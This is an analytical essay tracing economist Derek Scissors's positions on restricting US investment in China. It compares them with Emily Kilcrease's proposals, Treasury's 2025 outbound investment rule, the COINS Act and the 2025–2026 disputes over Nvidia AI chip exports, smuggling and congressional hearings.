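The other witness on his panel was Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She had worked on economic security at the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the trade representative's office. She agreed that Congress should restrict some outbound investment but disagreed with Scissors about which investment mattered most.

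Kilcrease raised the same objection that Loevinger and Wildau had in 2020, that China had ample capital and could replace American money. She thought this especially likely because the United States would probably act alone at first. Scissors again pointed to China's debts and waste, and said China could fund its first priority but perhaps not its fifteenth. He expected the Communist Party's first priority to be its own control at home, ahead of the technologies that worry Washington. He also argued that American money was worth more than its face value, because American financiers boasted of finding good companies before anyone else. He did not want them discovering "diamonds in the rough" among China's mid-level chip producers or new AI app companies.

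Scissors's own forecast of a chip glut by 2027 weakens this reply, because it assumes that Beijing has more than enough money for industries it considers strategic. The skill of American stock-pickers also matters little when a pension fund buys every share in an index. On the objection that other countries would replace American investment, he could point to his testimony to the House subcommittee that other governments began considering reforms after Congress strengthened CFIUS, which screens foreign purchases. That is a reason to expect some allies to follow American restrictions on investment in China, though perhaps not quickly.

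Investors also complain that they can't trace how their money is used in China. Scissors found this ridiculous coming from people who ask clients for billions of dollars. He said firms know whom they are dealing with, and certainly know that they are not really investing in the Cayman Islands. He would not punish an honest mistake, and he expected fraudulent Chinese partners to be exposed over time. His argument is convincing for a venture fund that has negotiated with a start-up's founders, but less so for investors who buy shares in a large company with dozens of businesses. Scissors conceded that portfolio money can easily move from one sector to another.

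Scissors doubted that Americans learn much about Chinese technology companies by investing in them, a benefit some people cite in defense of investment. He argued that Chinese firms hide things even from their own government. He also argued that American investors would not willingly share what they learned with Washington, and that Beijing would cut them off if they did. He added that if learning about Chinese innovation justified helping Chinese companies, the United States could learn even more by giving China all its technology. Kilcrease had no doubt that investors learned something useful, but she worried more about what the Chinese companies gained from them.

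### Whole sectors or named companies

As in 2020, Scissors argued against naming particular companies, because the Chinese state could use others instead. He wanted rules for whole sectors or technologies, which would apply to any company working in them.

Scissors had been more supportive of company lists a year earlier. Representative Andy Barr had a bill to sanction Chinese companies named on four government lists, and in May 2023 Scissors told him it was "an excellent first step", partly because the existing lists confused investors. He added that the bill would not solve the problem of critical technologies. A company list can be useful in a case like Weichong's, where the complaint was about one company's conduct. A sector-wide rule would have caught Weichong only if Congress had included chip-making equipment among the sectors covered.

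Kilcrease wanted both kinds of restriction. She agreed that company lists are slow and come after the damage, and that companies can evade them through shell companies. But when the government already knows that a company is acting against American security, she saw no reason to let Americans invest in it. She proposed extending Treasury's military-company list from traded securities to every kind of investment.

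When Commissioner Jonathan Stivers raised the same point, Scissors answered that the Entity List didn't work. By his estimate, about 75 percent of applications to deal with the companies on it succeeded. He wanted to fix that before applying the list to investment. His criticism of Commerce is fair, but Congress could do both at once. Kilcrease had the stronger argument. Her system covered whole technologies, so it would still apply if a company changed its name.

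### Kilcrease's alternative

Kilcrease built her proposal around what she called "smart money", investment that brings know-how along with capital. To run a chip factory, a company needs designs and machines, but it also has to manage complicated supply chains, keep skilled workers and find customers in a highly competitive market. An experienced American investor can help with all of this, and export controls are poorly suited to stopping that help. A start-up may also gain coaching, contacts and a better reputation. She thought passive investment carried less risk and was the easiest kind for China to replace.

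She would first make investors notify the government, in confidence, when they put money into Chinese companies whose products would need an American export licence. The duty would initially cover passive investment too, so that officials could see the full extent of the investment. Scissors wanted published figures for sectors, but he also wanted the government, including some members of Congress, to see individual deals, because a single American investor can be decisive for a company with no other source of capital.

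Her bans would cover military technology, advanced semiconductors and frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. For AI, she proposed a computing-power threshold like those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which would give investors a number to check. To choose technologies more generally, she suggested copying the thresholds that export controls already use and then looking for gaps, which is more specific than anything Scissors offered.

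They also disagreed about which department should be in charge. Kilcrease chose Treasury because it has the financial intelligence and long experience of enforcing sanctions. Scissors mildly preferred the Defense Department because Treasury had stalled under two presidents. The Defense Department would probably still need Treasury's help to trace the money. Neither wanted officials to approve investments one by one. Scissors wanted clear bans, "more like a wall". He had compared his plan to CFIUS in his written statement, but he explained that he was mainly defending the committee's reputation.

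### The August 2023 order

By the time of the hearing, the Biden administration had proposed its own restrictions in an executive order of August 2023. The order would require Americans to report some investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence, and would prohibit others. The Treasury Department was still writing the rules.

Scissors thought the proposed rules might be "better than nothing, barely". They left out publicly traded securities, by far the largest part of the money. Treasury had also asked the public for basic data on American investment in the three technologies, two years after the White House first raised the subject. Scissors took this as evidence that Treasury had never tried to find out, and said he could have written the rules in a week. Kilcrease thought the order took broadly the right approach, with clear limits on a few dangerous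 technologies, though she too wanted Congress to replace it with a law.

Scissors and Kilcrease agreed that the proposed investment ban's main weakness on AI was that it covered only software intended exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Kilcrease pointed out that almost any AI system also has civilian uses, so the ban would probably cover nothing. Scissors called the standard "intentionally disingenuous". He said he did not know how dangerous advanced AI was, but thought it irresponsible to assume that a system was safe because it also had a commercial use. He expected the rules to take effect in 2025 at the earliest, when the winner of the presidential election could decide whether to enforce them.

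## Investment law and AI chip policy after his 2024 testimony

In his May 2024 statement, his latest known testimony, Scissors predicted that the Biden administration's limits on investment in China would take effect in 2025 at the earliest. Treasury proposed full regulations in June 2024, and the final version took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Donald Trump returned to office.

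### What Treasury restricted

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) sets out the final rule. It covers semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence, and applies only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Americans may not invest in the activities Treasury considers most dangerous, such as making chip-design software, certain advanced chips or supercomputers. They may invest in some less dangerous ones, such as designing ordinary chips, but must notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

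Treasury's final rule covers much more AI than the plan Scissors had called "intentionally disingenuous", which covered only software with no civilian purpose. The ban now applies if the Chinese developer intends any military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, even alongside civilian ones. It also applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, whatever its purpose, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must report deals involving systems above 10^23. Kilcrease had asked for a computing threshold at the same hearing as Scissors. Treasury's main threshold, 10^25, is a tenth of the figure in Biden's 2023 order on AI.

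Suppose again that a Chinese electronics group founds a chip subsidiary in Shanghai. If the subsidiary designs the kinds of advanced chips that Treasury lists, an American venture fund can no longer buy a quarter of it. If it designs ordinary chips, the fund can invest but has to tell Treasury. Once the subsidiary's shares trade on a stock exchange, an American pension fund can buy them in either case, as long as it gets only the usual rights of a small shareholder and the company is not on Treasury's older list of military companies.

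Treasury made this exception because it was mainly worried about what Kilcrease called "smart money", and index funds raise little of that concern. Scissors cared more about the amounts. By his figures, the exempted kind of investment made up about four-fifths of the total at the end of 2022, although much of that money was in companies unrelated to chips, quantum technology or AI.

Policy came closer to Scissors's position on tracing money. He had ridiculed investors who said they could not find out how Chinese companies used their funds. Treasury now holds an investor responsible for whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed, and considers the questions the investor asked and the contractual assurances it sought. Even a Cayman Islands holding company can fall under the rule if a Chinese company working on a listed technology accounts for more than half of its revenue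 or of certain other financial measures. The rule also covers new joint ventures and subsidiaries in the listed technologies, although Congress had dropped joint ventures from the CFIUS bill in 2018.

Scissors's verdict that the rules would be "better than nothing, barely" was too harsh on AI, but it is still partly fair for investment as a whole. Treasury expected only about 318 notifications a year, from 180 investors. There is little evidence of how much investment the rules have prevented. The holdings Scissors cited predate them, and newer totals would not show their effect, because those totals change with share prices and consist largely of exempt securities.

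### What Congress put into law

Scissors also wanted Congress to write the restrictions into law so that a later president could not drop them. At a July 2025 hearing, Warren Davidson, the Republican chairman of a House Financial Services subcommittee, called for an outbound investment law with "severe sanctions". Scissors did not testify, but Brian Reissaus, a senior adviser at the law firm Freshfields and formerly the senior career official for CFIUS, cited Scissors's AEI figures showing that Chinese spending in the United States had been negligible since 2018, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025). Reissaus concluded that widening CFIUS further would mostly burden harmless investors from friendly countries, and he thought ambiguities in the new outbound rule made it hard to follow.

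Another witness, Sarah Bauerle Danzman of Indiana University, wanted much narrower limits than Scissors did. In her prepared remarks (Bauerle Danzman, 2025, *Dr. Sarah Bauerle Danzman testifies before the House Committee on Financial Services*), she argued that Washington should restrict investment only in technologies where the United States is ahead of China. She thought restrictions on other technologies would probably do too much harm to American innovation. She also expected unilateral US financial sanctions to annoy allies and backfire.

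Scissors had called the cost of a ban trivial, but his estimate for portfolio investment counted only investors' lost returns and left out any effect on innovation. Bauerle Danzman gave no figure for that effect. Her proposal to check the costs and benefits regularly is sensible, and it would need much the same data Scissors had been asking for.

Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the act adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the three technologies in Treasury's rule. Congress justified covering whole technologies with reasoning similar to Scissors's. The text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* refers to "countless known and unknown entities" that develop technology useful to the Chinese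 military.

Congress targeted individual companies as well as technologies. The president may, but need not, forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of a named Chinese company's shares or debt, including securities traded on an exchange. This power applies only to companies that knowingly have significant operations in China's defence or surveillance-technology sectors, so it would probably not cover a Chinese AI developer with purely commercial customers.

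The president must report by 18 December 2026 on whether any company on Treasury's military-company list meets that test. A second report, due a year later, must cover whether companies on several other government lists, including the Entity List, belong on Treasury's list. This is a much weaker version of Representative Barr's 2023 bill to sanction listed companies, which Scissors had supported. The law is closer to Kilcrease's combination of technology rules and company lists than to Scissors's preference for technology rules alone.

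| What Scissors asked for in May 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published figures on American investment in China by sector | Treasury receives confidential notices of some deals, which cannot show total holdings |
| Three to six critical sectors written into law | Five technologies in law |
| A ban on all investment in those sectors | A ban on some activities and notification for others, with an exception for publicly traded securities |
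| If Congress can't agree on a list, a ban based on past export and CFIUS decisions | Not needed, because Congress agreed on a list |
| Criminal penalties for evasion, and heavy fines for repeated accidents | Prison for wilful violations, and civil fines that can reach twice the value of the deal |
| The Defense Department in charge of any licences | Treasury in charge, including of exemptions |
| Enough money and staff | $150 million a year authorised for two fiscal years |

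The $150 million that Congress has authorised is generous compared with CFIUS's fiscal 2025 budget, which Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) puts at about $45 million, including fees. But Congress still has to appropriate the money. The law expires after seven years, in December 2032. In 2018 Scissors mocked the idea of an expiry date for the CFIUS reform.

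Little had changed for investors by late 2026. The Act left Treasury's existing rule in place until the department writes new regulations, which are due by March 2027, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Another firm, Steptoe, noted that Congress mostly kept the existing types of covered deal and left many details to Treasury, a department in which Scissors had little faith. Skadden's lawyers did not expect the changes to have a major effect on American investment abroad, but they did expect investors to have more work checking deals (*US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026).

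### Selling the chips instead

While Congress tightened limits on investment, the Trump administration loosened those on AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips for training and running AI systems. After the October 2022 export controls, it sold China weakened versions, the last of which was the H20. In April 2025 the administration stopped those sales too, but it soon reversed the decision, and by July they were set to resume. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, warned that this threatened American dominance, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025).

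In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, though not the company's more advanced Blackwell chips. Morgan Stanley estimated that the H20's performance was 75 percent below the H200's, which makes the H200 about four times as powerful. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it was nearly six times as powerful. Both estimates appear in the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia sellout to China threatens US national security*.

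Scissors and his AEI colleague Zack Cooper saw the H200 decision as the latest case of the administration giving in to Chinese pressure, according to *A World Transformed* (2025), a digest of AEI's work. The decision also reversed the mismatch that Scissors had complained about in 2020, when Washington restricted exports more tightly than investment. By the end of 2025, an American venture fund could not back a Chinese designer of advanced AI chips, but Nvidia could get permission to sell such chips to Chinese companies. Both the 2020 and 2025 policies would conflict with his rule that limits on capital and technology should be about equally strict.

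The government sought 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue and 25 percent of its H200 sales. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House committees on 2 December 2026 that the company had paid nothing on the H20, according to Bardella (2026), who reported from the transcript in *THE AGENDA*. Nvidia maintained that the Constitution and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbid fees on exports.

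### Can China be kept dependent?

The main argument for selling AI chips to China is that Chinese companies will come to rely on American chips and have less reason to buy from Chinese rivals such as Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* noted a related concern that controls push China to develop its own chips, but added that Beijing already pursued self-reliance and restricted foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese firms caught up.

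Scissors attacked the dependence argument in "You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab", a commentary of 16 November 2026. He wrote that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and others "utterly fail to grasp" that Xi Jinping intends to make China less dependent on the world, and that they ignore Xi's successes so far (Scissors 2026, in *US-China*).

Beijing's behaviour mostly supports Scissors. In March 2026 Lawfare described China as both approving and throttling imports of the chips at issue. By May China was refusing to let any of its companies buy the H200, according to a report by Meaghan Tobin and Tripp Mickle reproduced in Low's *China Spurns Nvidia AI Chip Trump Says It Has Permission To Buy* (2026). Low thought Beijing wanted to build its own chips but was also holding out for Blackwell. If Low is right about Blackwell, China might still buy American chips that were good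 enough.

Even then, Beijing would decide how many Nvidia chips to let in and for how long. That control lets it guarantee Huawei a share of the market, the kind of subsidy Scissors ranked as China's worst in 2012. Chinese AI companies might prefer Nvidia if they were free to choose, but Nvidia can offer a better chip than Huawei and still lose the sale, which makes it hard to use exports to hold Huawei back.

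The effectiveness of export controls is disputed. A 2025 opinion piece in Fortune argued that they had barely slowed China while significantly damaging the US economy, and that Washington should drop them and concentrate on innovation. Stratechery's *China*, a collection of technology analysis, includes an endorsement of the H200 decision. Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in September 2026 that controls delay China but cannot secure a lasting lead.

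Scissors could accept Wessner's view without changing his own much. He had already expected China to replace foreign semiconductor companies, and a delay can be valuable if AI is advancing quickly. But he would have to say how long a delay would justify the lost sales, and he gives no such estimate in his testimony. His argument about Xi shows that selling chips is unlikely to bring lasting influence, but not how much damage the chips would do in the meantime.

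### Smuggling, remote access and the December hearings

Chips also reached China without permission. In June 2026 David Feith, who had testified alongside Scissors three years earlier, told the Senate Banking Committee that "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology appeared to have reached China through smuggling and loopholes (Feith (2026)). In 2023 he had thought the chip rules could foil China's plans if officials enforced them diligently. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, had ended up in China.

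A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), valued the restricted chips at $10 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1.5 gigawatts, because that many chips would normally cost well over $10 billion. But if smuggling is as large as either figure implies, the controls have not yet been tested as written, which weakens the claim that they have failed on their merits.

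Members of Congress had several bills to deal with the problem:

- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use location checks or similar measures, so that they could tell whether an advanced chip had left its authorised place. The Daily Signal's *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* (2026) supported it.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law and let Congress review other sales of advanced chips, much as it reviews arms sales.
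- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet.
- The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers serve American customers before they export to China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that it would revive key parts of a Biden rule on worldwide chip exports, which Trump had withdrawn in May 2025.

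The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to what Scissors had wanted for investment, which was a prohibition that the president can't quietly drop. The H20 reversal, which took about three months, is good evidence for his view that executive action does not last. Location checks would address a narrower problem. They could detect a server that someone had moved from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese company in Shanghai that rents the server in Malaysia and trains its model remotely. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on this kind of remote access.

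Nvidia's compliance came under scrutiny in November because of its sales to Megaspeed, a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. On 23 November, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Audrye Wong (2026) argued that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China. The piece followed Scissors's 9 November commentary, "Last Chance for Republicans on China". In May 2024, he had called AI too broad a category for an investment ban. In the Nvidia commentary, he and Wong treat the AI race as a reason for Congress to act.

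House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December and Teter the next day. When asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled chip it had sold, Teter answered, "Every one? No." The answer strengthens the case for location checks, but it does not show that Nvidia broke the law, and Huang maintained that it had not. Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi (2026) described senators of both parties as furious and reported that the Republican Jim Banks was especially angry about Nvidia's lobbying on the GAIN AI Act. That day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that lawmakers were considering new limits and that Trump might have to bargain with them.
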